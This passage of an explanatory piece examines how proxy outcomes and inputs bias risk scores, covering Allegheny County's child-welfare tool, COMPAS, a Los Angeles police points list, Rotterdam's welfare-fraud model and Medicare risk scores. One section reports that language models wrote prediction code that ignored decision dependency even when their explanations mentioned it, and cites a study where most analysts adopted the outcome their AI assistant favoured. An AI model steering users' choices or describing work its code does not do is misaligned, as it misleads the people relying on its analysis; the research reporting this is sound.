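Court hearings reduce the label bias that comes from staff's judgment but don't eliminate it. A judge is a safeguard against removals that rest on one caseworker's opinion, but judges rule only on the cases that reach them, and the county's staff have a large say in which ones do. If staff investigate some families more readily than others who pose the same danger, the first group will have more removals even if every judge is fair.

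### The comparison with hospital records

The developers answered mainly with the hospital-visit comparison that Coston and colleagues cite, in which the developers linked the county's reports to the records of the children's hospital that most local children use.

On Version 1's removal scale, 0.65% of children with the top score of 20 had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those who scored 1. For Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared children in reports the tool classed as high risk with all the others. They reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the high-risk group had twice the odds of a later hospital visit. They included cancer as a placebo test, since a measure of maltreatment shouldn't predict it.

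| Reason for the hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the score is connected with harm and not only with what officials do. The connection is weaker for Black children, who account for 44% of the records. This would happen if officials had removed some Black children at a lower level of danger, but there could be other causes, such as differences in where families go for treatment.

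The cancer result is less reassuring than the developers suggest. They report no strong correlation and conclude that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. For all children together, the odds ratio of 1.23 is compatible with no difference. Among children who are not Black, however, it is 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than the odds ratio for abuse injuries in the same group. This may be due to chance, because cancer is rare in children and the 82,211 records cover only 46,507 children, so one sick child could count several times. It may also mean that high-scoring families use this hospital more, which would inflate the injury figures too.

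Injuries are an imprecise measure of maltreatment. Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012), in *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, studied 260,294 English hospital admissions of children under five with a fracture or a head or neck injury. Hospital staff had recorded signs of maltreatment in 3.2% of them. Some cases surely went unrecognised, but most childhood injuries are accidents, and accidents may be more common in families that are poor but not neglectful. Medical records alone also identify maltreatment poorly. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* (2026) reports low to moderate accuracy for models designed to identify abuse and neglect from the bills of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

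*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) also criticizes the hospital comparison because the authorities would probably step in once they considered a family high risk. Help for the family might prevent injuries and make the score look less valid than it is, while closer supervision might send more children to hospital for minor injuries and make the score look more valid. The tool was not yet in use when the county took these reports, but staff could already see much of the information it uses.

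### The audit, the casenotes and the county's replies

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the tool's weights and training data from the county for its audit, *The Devil is in the Details*. The ACLU objects that the tool influences the same agency actions it predicts. A high score makes an investigation more likely, an investigation can lead to a removal, and the removal counts as a correct prediction. The ACLU asks how anyone can tell when such a tool has made an error.

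The records used to train Version 2 followed children only until 31 July 2016, and the county introduced the tool that August, so the tool cannot have influenced those records. The loop is still a problem for anyone who uses later records to measure the tool's accuracy or train a new version.

The county's 2024 review contains a partial reply. Once staff have decided to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so it cannot sway them towards a removal. But the score still affects which families are investigated.

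The ACLU also criticises the county for showing only the highest score in a household. In one of its examples, someone reports a concern about a five-year-old who scores 5. The child's 15-year-old sibling scores 18, so the whole family goes into the "high-risk protocol", under which staff investigate unless a supervisor overrules it. The county already assessed every child in the household before it adopted the tool. But showing only the highest score changes what the number refers to, from the removal of the child in the report to the removal of any child in the home. The ACLU calculates that this rule puts 33% of Black households and 20% of other households in the high-risk group.

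The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published. The county's 2024 review addresses critics more generally, arguing that people should compare the tool with the alternatives of unaided judgement or a checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand. In California, researchers compared the 7% of children rated most at risk by a similar model with the 7% rated most at risk by a widely used checklist. Of the model's group, 74.9% went into foster care, against 50.3% of the checklist's. The model's group also had more repeat reports (29.5% had three or more, against 12.7%) and more confirmed allegations (33.0% against 12.8%).

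This is a fair argument against using the checklist to forecast, but it doesn't establish what the model measures. All three outcomes come from the child-protection system, and a model built from that system's records should predict them well.

Studies of caseworkers' notes and conversations suggest what such records leave out. Moon and colleagues describe earlier research by Saxena and others, who found that risk scores treat risk as a fixed property of a family, while casenotes show it rising and falling. Some of the risk came from the child welfare system, for instance through a shortage of good foster homes. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past and missed the context, and they seldom changed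 their decisions to match it.

Moon and colleagues also ran their own test at an agency in the American Midwest that helps parents get their children back. They used two standard risk questionnaires and the casenotes of 277 families to predict whether the children would go home. The best model based on questionnaires alone was right in 86.4% of cases, but mainly because most children did go home. It identified only 16.7% of the children who did not, fewer than the 20% that random guessing would have found. A model based on topics in the casenotes identified 35.7%.

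They conclude that agencies should move away from predictive scores, but the result doesn't quite support that, at least for a tool like Allegheny's. The study was small and tested questionnaires that parents and caseworkers fill in, not a model built from thousands of linked records. Caseworkers and a court also decide whether a child goes home, so a questionnaire could measure danger well and still fail to predict that decision. The study is more useful as evidence that such decisions depend on much besides the danger to the child, which is a reason to be careful about treating removal as a measure of harm.

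The county was still using the tool in October 2026. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page at that time that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". On another page, the department says that the tool predicts "future involvement in child welfare", which is closer to what the model was trained on. The hospital comparison gives some support to the first description, but staff who read that first description could easily take a high score as a forecast of injury or neglect.

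### Outcomes that past decisions have changed

A proxy outcome can mislead even when it is the right event, because earlier decisions affected whether it happened. Suppose the town has been fitting handrails for some years and now has a complete and accurate record of falls. Among residents with an old fracture, 40% fall in a year without a handrail and 10% fall with one. The service has fitted rails for 80% of them, so their recorded rate is 16%. Residents without a fracture have no rails, and 20% of them fall. A model trained on everyone would rank the people with fractures as the safer group because the rails prevented many of their falls.

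Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem decision dependency. The decision requires the expected outcome if nobody intervenes, which they write as E[Y(0) | X], where X is the model's input data about a person and Y(0) is that person's outcome without the intervention. A model trained on all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under past decisions.

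Unlike a bad proxy, this problem has a fairly simple remedy, which is to train the model only on people who did not get the intervention (T = 0):

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

In the town, that gives the correct rates of 40% and 20%. The equation holds only if people who got the intervention would, without it, have fared the same as people with the same X who did not get it. There must also be some people without the intervention at every value of X. The first condition would fail if the fitters had chosen the frailest residents by sight and nobody had recorded frailty.

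By this reasoning, Allegheny's model has a mismatch separate from the dispute over removals. The developers trained Version 2 only on the 45,801 records in which the county had investigated. The model therefore estimates the chance of removal if the county investigates, but staff deciding whether to investigate need to know what will happen if it does not. Suppose an investigator visits a neglected child, arranges help for the parents, and the child stays at home. The county records the child as not removed, and similar children will get lower scores, even though the visit may have kept the child safe.

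Version 1's re-referral model was trained on children the county had not investigated, so it matched the decision better, even though a repeat report was a poor measure of harm. But it probably failed the first condition, because staff relied heavily on the nature of the allegation when choosing whom to investigate, and Version 1 did not use the allegation as an input.

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write prediction code, so Zhang and Coston tested whether code from 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models would account for decision dependency. They gave each model a task description and sample data from child welfare, health care or employment. Without any hint about the problem, none of the six models tested in August 2026 wrote code that addressed it in the child-welfare and health-care tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses.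 For employment, the older models addressed it in 20% of responses and the newer ones in 78%.

In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. One response from GPT-6 Astra stated that its predictions described risk under past screening practices, not risk without services. When the researchers specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, models wrote suitable code 99 to 100% of the time. The newer models nearly always did so when given only a plain description of the intervention and of how staff would use the predictions.

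An analyst who lets software choose the outcome may not notice later if the choice was wrong. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which researchers randomly assigned AI assistants an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the expert analysts working with them chose the measure their assistant favoured.

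## Deciding whether neighbourhood and official records belong in the score

Organisations often cannot replace a flawed outcome such as arrest, but they can still choose a score's inputs. In the town, distance to the ambulance station would help a model predict call-outs, though it does not affect who falls. For scores like COMPAS, the comparable inputs are a person's neighbourhood and records of official attention, such as police stops. These inputs can improve the prediction of arrests while making the score a worse guide to offending.

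### Two areas with different policing

Suppose that in each of two areas, A and B, half the people commit 5 offences a year and half commit 10. Police detect 10% of offences in A and 20% in B, and arrest the offender each time. A person's yearly arrests follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady rate. For someone who averages λ arrests a year, the chance of exactly one arrest in a year is λe^(−λ).

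Suppose a person in A had one arrest last year. Light offenders there average 0.5 arrests a year and heavy offenders average 1, so their chances of exactly one arrest are 0.303 and 0.368. The two groups are equally large, so the chance that this person is a heavy offender is 0.368 / (0.303 + 0.368), or 55%. In B, light offenders average 1 arrest a year and heavy offenders average 2, so their chances of exactly one arrest are 0.368 and 0.271, and a person with one arrest has a 42% chance of being a heavy offender.

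| A person with one arrest last year | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being a heavy offender | 55% | 42% |
| Expected offences next year | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Expected arrests next year | 0.77 | 1.42 |

One arrest is weaker evidence of heavy offending in B than in A, because police in B catch a larger share of offences. The person in B will probably commit slightly fewer offences than the person in A, but can expect almost twice as many arrests.

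A model trained on arrests and given each person's area would rank everyone in B above everyone in A. Someone in B with no arrests last year would get a prediction of 1.27 arrests, and someone in A with two would get 0.85, although the person in A can be expected to commit more offences (8.5 against 6.3). Without the area, the model would rank people by their past arrests alone, with an AUC of 0.67 for telling heavy offenders from light ones. Adding the area lowers that AUC to 0.59, even though it makes the arrest predictions more accurate.

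### When an extra input does harm

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens in general. They write Y for the true outcome and Y′ for the proxy outcome. X stands for the inputs that the model will use in any case, such as age and past arrests, and Z for the input in question, such as neighbourhood. They compare two models, both trained on the proxy:

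- with Z: Ŷ(X,Z) = E[Y′ | X, Z]
- without Z: Ŷ(X) = E[Y′ | X]

Their theorem gives the difference between the two models' mean squared errors when the analyst checks them against the true outcome:

E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = (E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]) − 2·E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)]

If the difference is positive, adding Z makes predictions of the true outcome worse. The bracket on the right is the amount by which Z improves prediction of the proxy, and it is never negative. The covariance compares people with the same X, and it is negative if those with higher predictions from the fuller model tend to have lower true outcomes. The right-hand side is then positive, and adding Z does more harm the more it helps to predict the proxy.

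The condition is simpler for a single input, Z, that enters the prediction linearly. If Z's correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs among people with the same X, the analyst should leave Z out. The same is true if Z helps to predict the proxy but has no correlation with the true outcome once X is fixed.

Including Z does harm if its relationships with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs, but it can also do harm when the signs match. In the linear case, the equation implies that including a Z positively related to the proxy is harmful whenever its covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the proxy.

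Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with a small artificial model in which every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Heavier policing and more offending each raise arrests, with a weight of 0.4. A parameter β sets how much more offending occurs in heavily policed neighbourhoods. If β is zero, then among people with the same past arrests, neighbourhood has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future offending. The second figure is negative because, as in areas A and B, people need fewer offences to build up a given arrest record where there are more police. With these settings, the two covariances have opposite signs only while β is below about 0.09, but the model without neighbourhood has smaller errors until β reaches about 0.38. Including neighbourhood can therefore make the score worse even when it has a real, moderate link with offending.

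### What the data cannot settle

An analyst can calculate the correlation between neighbourhood and arrests from the records, but needs an assumption to estimate the correlation between neighbourhood and offending, because that depends on offences that nobody recorded.

Suppose instead that police detect 10% of offences in both areas, and that people in B commit 10 or 20 offences a year. The arrest records would look exactly the same as before. But a person with one arrest would now be expected to commit 14.2 offences a year in B, against 7.7 in A, so the model that includes area would correctly rank the person in B higher. The analyst could not tell which description is true from arrest data alone, however much of it there was.

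The first of the two case studies by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues deals with this by trying many assumptions. They took 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019 and trained two models to predict rearrest. One used age and number of past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests. Since they had no record of true reoffending, they simulated it, giving each person this probability of a new offence:

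logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

Here logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability, Z is 1 for a high-policing district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the unknown link between district and offending. In the comparison, ρ ranged from −2 to 2. The simpler model, which left out the district, had the higher AUC for offending when ρ was negative, and the model that included it had the higher AUC when ρ was sufficiently positive. The AUCs ranged from roughly 0.68 to 0.74, so the choice of model changed the AUC by at most about 0.06. The comparison is useful for seeing how the decision depends on ρ, but it provides no evidence about ρ's real value.

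The second study did have a measure of the true outcome. It used synthetic data, designed to protect patients' privacy, that Obermeyer and colleagues released with their study of spending as a stand-in for medical need. The researchers compared two models that predicted future spending. The larger had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details such as race, and the smaller had only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of these patients and also selected more Black patients.

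This is stronger evidence that extra inputs can do harm, because it does not rely on outcomes the researchers simulated. It is less informative about neighbourhood, because the inputs they removed were mainly financial and demographic.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that organisations with no measure of the true outcome collect one for a small sample of people. The sample would be enough to compare sets of inputs, even if it were too small to train a model. If that isn't possible, the analyst can repeat the comparison under a range of plausible assumptions. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) recommends the same kind of sensitivity analysis for fairness tests. Its example is a hiring model trained on performance reviews, which are often discriminatory.

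### How well arrest stands in for offending

Differences between places in arrest rates for the same behaviour are more plausible for some offences than for others. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study that used surveys and fieldwork to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than white people who did, because police concentrated on certain parts of the city. Another study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that neighbourhoods where drivers sped equally often received different numbers of tickets.

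Police find most drug and traffic offences by looking for them. Victims or witnesses usually report violent crime, and police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for it. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence also roughly matches what victims report in surveys. Some researchers therefore treat violent arrests as a nearly unbiased measure of violent offending.

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016 to calculate how often an offence known to the police led to an arrest. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white.

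| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested, contrary to what many critics of risk scores would expect. Much of the difference came from where people lived. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville and its surroundings, the figures were 54% and 57%. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white one, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

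Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Researchers cannot separate the two using these records. The records may also exaggerate differences between places, since some police forces may not report incidents that ended without an arrest.

These results make neighbourhood a doubtful input for violent crime too, but the error runs in the opposite direction. A model trained on rearrests in both cities would give people in Memphis a lower chance of rearrest, and so would tend to underestimate their risk of reoffending. Few rapes lead to an arrest, so a score can also make sex offenders look safer than people who commit assaults, even if both are equally likely to reoffend. Leaving neighbourhood out doesn't remove the effect of policing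 from the score, because a person's number of past arrests also depends on local arrest rates.

Later work has tried to include unreported crimes. Victims reported only about two in five violent incidents to the police in 2019, according to the national crime survey that Fogliato and colleagues cite. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) combined police records with that survey and found that the chance of arrest is considerably lower when the calculation includes unreported crimes.

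*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) applies the same idea to people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. It estimates each group's number of offences by dividing the group's arrests by its arrest rate per offence. If arrest rates differ between groups, people with the same arrest history may have committed very different numbers of offences. Comparing people with the same arrest history makes risk scores seem only modestly biased, but this comparison assumes that the rates are equal.

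*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that many rearrest tools have a reputation for objectivity because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same prediction. Under that rule, two such people from areas A and B would be treated alike even though their expected offending differs. That difference is much smaller than the gap that a model that includes area would wrongly put between them.

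Predicting only violent rearrests is one way to avoid the biases of drug policing. But *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that such rearrests are fairly rare, so there may be too few of them to train a good model.

### Neighbourhood and COMPAS scores in Broward County

Even an organisation that wants only to predict arrests should ask how much neighbourhood data improves the prediction. In *Predictive Power at What Cost*, Jabri (2019) studied this for COMPAS, using the scores of 4,775 Black, white and Hispanic men arrested in Broward County, Florida. She linked their addresses to census tracts, the small areas for which the US census publishes figures.

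Jabri could not see the COMPAS formula, so she used regression to estimate what went into the scores. She first modelled each man's score using his criminal record, age and current charge, then added his neighbourhood in two ways. One model used five facts about his census tract: the shares of residents who were Black, Hispanic, poor, educated beyond school and in the labour force. The other estimated a separate effect for each tract.

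In her models, neighbourhood accounted for only about 3 to 7% of the explained variation in scores, but for 19 to 24% of the gap between Black and white men's average scores. The difference in score between a tract a quarter of the way up the range and one three-quarters of the way up was equivalent to as much as nearly four prior offences.

To test how the tract facts affected accuracy, Jabri subtracted their estimated contribution from each score, flagged about the same number of men as before, and compared both versions with rearrests over two years.

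| | COMPAS score | Neighbourhood's contribution removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, everyone | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Correct predictions, Black men | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Correct predictions, white men | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| Flagged among Black men not rearrested | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| Flagged among white men not rearrested | 21.9% | 27.1% |

In her introduction, she puts the overall effect of neighbourhood at between −0.03 and 0.04 percentage points in correct predictions. The changes in her detailed results are about ten times as large, though still small. Correct predictions rise by 0.3 to 0.4 points with the tract facts and fall by 0.3 to 0.5 points when every tract has its own effect. The larger figures are probably right, since they follow directly from the accuracy rates she reports.

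On either set of figures, removing neighbourhood would barely reduce overall accuracy. Among men who were not rearrested, the score would flag fewer Black men and more white men.

Jabri's results do not show that COMPAS uses addresses. Northpointe's list of inputs for the general risk scale omits neighbourhood but includes criminal associates and drug involvement, which Jabri could not observe. If these vary by neighbourhood, her method would attribute part of their effect to neighbourhood. She also assumes that people who commit a crime are equally likely to be rearrested whatever their race, which the figures from Fogliato and colleagues make doubtful. The study is therefore good evidence about the trade-off between accuracy in predicting arrests and the gap in scores, but it can't show whether neighbourhood made COMPAS a better or worse measure of offending.

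### The case for using all the data

Many researchers would still give the model every available input. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite the criminologist Richard Berk and the economist Charles Manski for this view. On this view, an informative input will improve the predictions, and the fitting process will give an uninformative one no weight. An input can also help predict the outcome without causing it.

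The argument is sound when the proxy's errors are random. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove in their paper's supplement that if the proxy Y′ equals the true outcome Y plus an error S that is independent of all the inputs, then adding an input never increases the expected error in predicting Y. This would hold, for example, if clerks sometimes miscounted events but their mistakes didn't depend on whose record it was.

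Areas A and B provide another argument for keeping the information. The model without the area predicts 1.09 arrests for anyone with one past arrest, wherever they live. That is better than getting the order badly wrong, but it misses that the person in A offends more on average. An analyst who knew the detection rates could use the area to correct for them and do better than either model. Including the area does harm in this example because the outcome is arrests rather than offences, and dropping it is only a second-best remedy. But analysts seldom know the detection rates, and Fogliato and colleagues concluded that the police records they used were not enough on their own to make the correction.

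Neighbourhood may also affect reoffending directly. Jabri cites early evidence that people who move to a new area after prison reoffend less. If 62% or more of the people in neighbourhood B were heavy offenders, compared with half in A, people in B would no longer be lighter offenders than people in A with the same number of arrests. Some organisations also need to predict arrests rather than offending, such as a sheriff's office planning how many jail beds to staff.

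The arguments support using all the data when the proxy is close to the true outcome or is itself the thing of interest. They are weak for a court score trained on arrests, where the errors clearly aren't random. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise particular caution about inputs with no direct connection to the risk, because these often do little to improve predictions of the true outcome and can easily make them worse. A reasonable policy is to require that each input be justified by its relation to the construct, not only by a gain in predicting the proxy.

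### Points for police contacts in Los Angeles

Some inputs record what officials did rather than what the person did. The Los Angeles Police Department used one in its Chronic Offender Program, which ran from 2011 and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 police areas by the time of an audit in 2019. Analysts in each area added up points for people whose names came up in police reports, and the 12 with the most points went on the area's list. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the original formula gave:

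- 5 points for gang membership
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any earlier arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on the person's record
- 1 point for each "quality police contact" in the last two years

From 2017, each violent-crime arrest and each incident with a gun in the last two years earned 5 points.

Critics saw a feedback loop in the last item. At the National Academies workshop, the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork with the department, said officers had instructions to find, stop and interview people on the list. Each stop added a point, which made another stop more likely, so the score could rise without any change in the person's behaviour. Brayne said the department added these points because the first formula produced too long a list, but the inspector general lists them among the original criteria.

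The loop may have been weaker than this suggests. Police staff told the inspector general that a "quality" contact meant an interview card that mentioned a gun in the underlying incident, so an ordinary stop would not have counted. However, the department's written instructions did not include that definition or prevent an analyst from counting every stop. Officers also failed to find the person about 70% of the time when they tried to contact someone on the list or check on their parole or probation.

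The programme's stated purpose was to reduce violent and gun crime. In August 2018 its database held 637 people. Among those with a detailed breakdown of points, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime, and about half had no gun-related arrest. Most had fewer than five contacts, but several had between 20 and 45. Under the 2017 formula, 20 contacts were worth as many points as four arrests for violent crime.

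Some of the list's weaknesses came from officers' own choices, and a better formula would not have fixed them. Of the eight areas the auditors visited, five picked people on informal recommendations from officers and two did not use points. The database contained 112 people with zero points.

The department suspended the programme in August 2018 and proposed a new version without points for contacts or gang membership. In April 2019, Police Magazine (2019) reported that the police chief, Michel Moore, planned to scrap the programme.

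Dropping the points for police contacts makes sense even if they helped to predict arrests. If an officer stops someone because of what he is doing, the stop carries some information about him, but it carries none if the officer stops him because his name is on a list. A formula that counts both kinds of stop equally cannot separate his behaviour from the department's. Arrests have the same defect to a lesser degree, since they at least require evidence of a particular offence.

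### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used nearly all the data it had to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Its model had 315 inputs, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. The inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and dozens of details about people's appointments and other dealings with the welfare office. They also included caseworkers' subjective assessments, some of which concerned physical appearance.

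The training outcome was whether an earlier investigation had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not, so an honest mistake on a form counted as fraud.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model file and code from the city, which also accidentally disclosed the training data. With these, the reporters could run experiments on the model itself. They made two copies of the training data that differed in only one input, for example with everyone set to male in one and female in the other. They then ran the model on both copies and compared how many people scored above the cut-off for the riskiest tenth. Any difference had to come from the input they had changed.

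Changing everyone's record from good to poor Dutch on all the proficiency measures made people 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. People recorded as women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as the same people recorded as men. Age had the largest effect of any single input, with an average score of 0.45 at the oldest setting and 0.56 at the youngest.

The method also showed where simply comparing groups would mislead. Parents' share of the flagged group was 1.7 times their share of the whole dataset. But when the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the number flagged was only 1.09 times what it would be if the group were represented evenly. Most of the difference came from other things parents tend to have in common, such as a past relationship.

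The reporters then changed several inputs at once, giving everyone the profile of an Arabic-speaking man with poor Dutch who shared a home with three others in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70% of residents have a migrant background. More than 16% of the records then exceeded the cut-off, compared with 10% normally. This test doesn't isolate the district's effect, because the language and housing inputs also changed. The profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man.

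Several inputs from official records of meetings with the city also reflected whether someone had passed the Dutch language requirement, so deleting the language inputs would not have removed language from the score. Caseworkers wrote fewer comments on the "attitude" of people with poor Dutch, and the missing comments slightly raised those people's scores, even though a missing comment has no obvious connection to fraud.

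These experiments show which inputs the model used and how strongly, but they cannot show that the differences in scores were wrong, because the city did not release the results of past investigations for the people in the data. If younger recipients did break the rules more often, an accurate model would give them higher scores. Some of the artificial people also had unlikely combinations of traits, such as being over 60 and having a young child.

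There are good reasons to doubt that the patterns were real. Age was the model's most important input, but the training data had hardly any examples at the high-risk end. Only 52 people were under 27, about 0.4%, when a representative sample would have had around 880. The city had also chosen some people for investigation at random and others through anonymous tips, the model, or campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Investigators found breaches in about half of the training cases, compared with about 21% of people picked at random. If investigations prompted by tips find more fraud than those prompted by campaigns, and tips concern women more often, a model will learn to associate women with fraud even if men and women break the rules equally often. Training only on the randomly chosen cases would have avoided this, but with much less data.

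Even with 315 inputs, Rotterdam's model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random, according to the city's own evaluation.

Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly, before they built up large debts. It accepted the findings of bias and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. It agreed that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, but added that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. The city had changed the selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, and concluded that no version could be entirely free of bias.

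## Testing whether the score changes when a person moves home

The reporters who tested Rotterdam's model could change a claimant's district by editing the data. This shows how the model treats an address, but not how officials elsewhere would have recorded the same person. People who actually move home provide that evidence, because different doctors, caseworkers or police officers start writing their records while most facts about them stay the same.

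Suppose a 78-year-old woman moves across the river and her handrail score goes up. Her new house may have steep stairs, which would make her more likely to fall. The wardens on that side may give every older resident a pendant, and the model uses pendants as a predictor. Or the formula may count the distance to the ambulance station, or rank residents only against others in their district. Only the first explanation fits the claim that the score measures her risk of falling.

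| Why the score changed | In the town | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| True risk changed | The new house has steep stairs | Hip fractures, which hospitals record with or without a pendant, also become more common among people who make this move |
| Local officials record more or less | Wardens hand out pendants | The recorded inputs change soon after the move, but balance tests and fracture rates do not |
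| The formula uses the place | The formula counts distance to the station, or ranks people within a district | The score changes back when an analyst re-runs the formula with the old address or the old ranking group |

An evaluator therefore needs scores for the same people before and after a dated move, and ideally the formula too. It also helps to have people moving in both directions, because moving itself can change scores. For example, a new doctor may take a full medical history from every new patient, which would raise scores after any move. An outcome that is recorded the same way everywhere is the most direct evidence on whether the true risk changed, but it is also the hardest thing to find.

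### How Medicare scores its members

Researchers have used moves to test the score that sets Medicare's payments to private plans. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, explain how it works. Medicare's analysts start with people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. They run a regression of each person's total spending on age, sex and a list of medical conditions, which gives every condition a weight equal to the extra spending that usually goes with it. They then scale the weights so that the average person in traditional Medicare scores 1. A person's score r is the sum of the weights that apply, and the payment S is the score multiplied by a base amount C:

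r = x₁Λ₁ + x₂Λ₂ + x₃Λ₃ + …

S = C × r

Each x is 1 if the person has the condition or belongs to the age and sex group, and 0 if not. Each Λ is the matching weight. The base amount averaged about $10,000 a year in 2014, so a plan would have received about $11,000 for a member who scored 1.1. In the years that Geruso and Layton studied, a diagnosis of diabetes with acute complications added about $3,400 a year to the payment.

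A condition affects the score only if someone records it. A doctor takes notes on the patient, billing staff turn the notes into diagnosis codes, and the insurer sends the codes to Medicare, which uses them to set the next year's payment. If nobody enters a code for a patient's diabetes, the patient's x for diabetes is 0. Geruso and Layton point out that the system treats diagnosed conditions as properties of the person that do not depend on the insurer. Anyone who compares scores between regions has to assume that diagnosed conditions also do not depend on which region's doctors make the diagnosis.

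### Following people who moved

In *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices* (2010), Song, Skinner and colleagues tested that assumption about place. They sorted the 306 regions that researchers use to map American hospital care into fifths by how much Medicare spent on people in their last six months of life. Earlier research had found that this spending reflects how intensively local doctors treat patients more than how sick the patients are. Because they did not sort the regions by diagnoses, the grouping did not guarantee their result.

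They then found 51,914 people aged 65 or over who moved to another region once between 2001 and 2003, and used records from the two years before each move and the three years after it. They compared people who started in the same fifth of regions but moved to different fifths. Retired people are unlikely to know how intensively doctors practise where they might move, so the groups should have been about equally healthy before they moved.

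The records mostly support this. In the least intensive fifth, people who later moved to a more intensive region had an average score of 0.97 before the move, and those who moved within the fifth averaged 1.03. The support is weaker in the most intensive fifth, where people about to leave averaged 1.15 and those who moved within it averaged 1.28.

People received more diagnoses as they aged, but the size of the increase depended on where they moved. Among people who started in the least intensive fifth of regions, major diagnoses rose by 62% and laboratory tests by 24% if they stayed within that fifth. If they moved to a more intensive region, the increases were 101% and 74%. Each step up to a more intensive fifth added 5.9% to the Medicare score, after adjustment for age, sex, race and the score before the move. By the end, people who had moved to the most intensive fifth had scores 19%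 higher than people who had moved to the least intensive.

Song and colleagues used deaths to check whether the higher scores reflected worse health. The relative risk of dying within a year was 0.94 both for people who moved to more intensive regions and for people who moved to less intensive ones. Death is a useful check because a local doctor's habits hardly affect whether a death is recorded. The equal risk doesn't settle the question, since better care in the intensive regions could have saved enough people to hide a real difference in health. But the researchers found no survival advantage after three years either, and the two groups had similar records before they moved.

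The inflated scores also distort comparisons between hospitals. Analysts usually adjust a hospital's death rate for how sick its patients were, using the same diagnoses, so a hospital could seem to save more lives because its doctors record more illnesses. Song and colleagues calculate that scores 19% too high would make a hospital's adjusted death rate look 15% lower than it should.

### How much of the gap belongs to the place

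Song and colleagues showed that place affects the score, but a regional correction requires an estimate of how much. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, developed a way to calculate it. They were mainly interested in why some regions use more health care than others, but they also applied the method to measures of health. They treat measured health as the sum of true health and an error that depends partly on the region:

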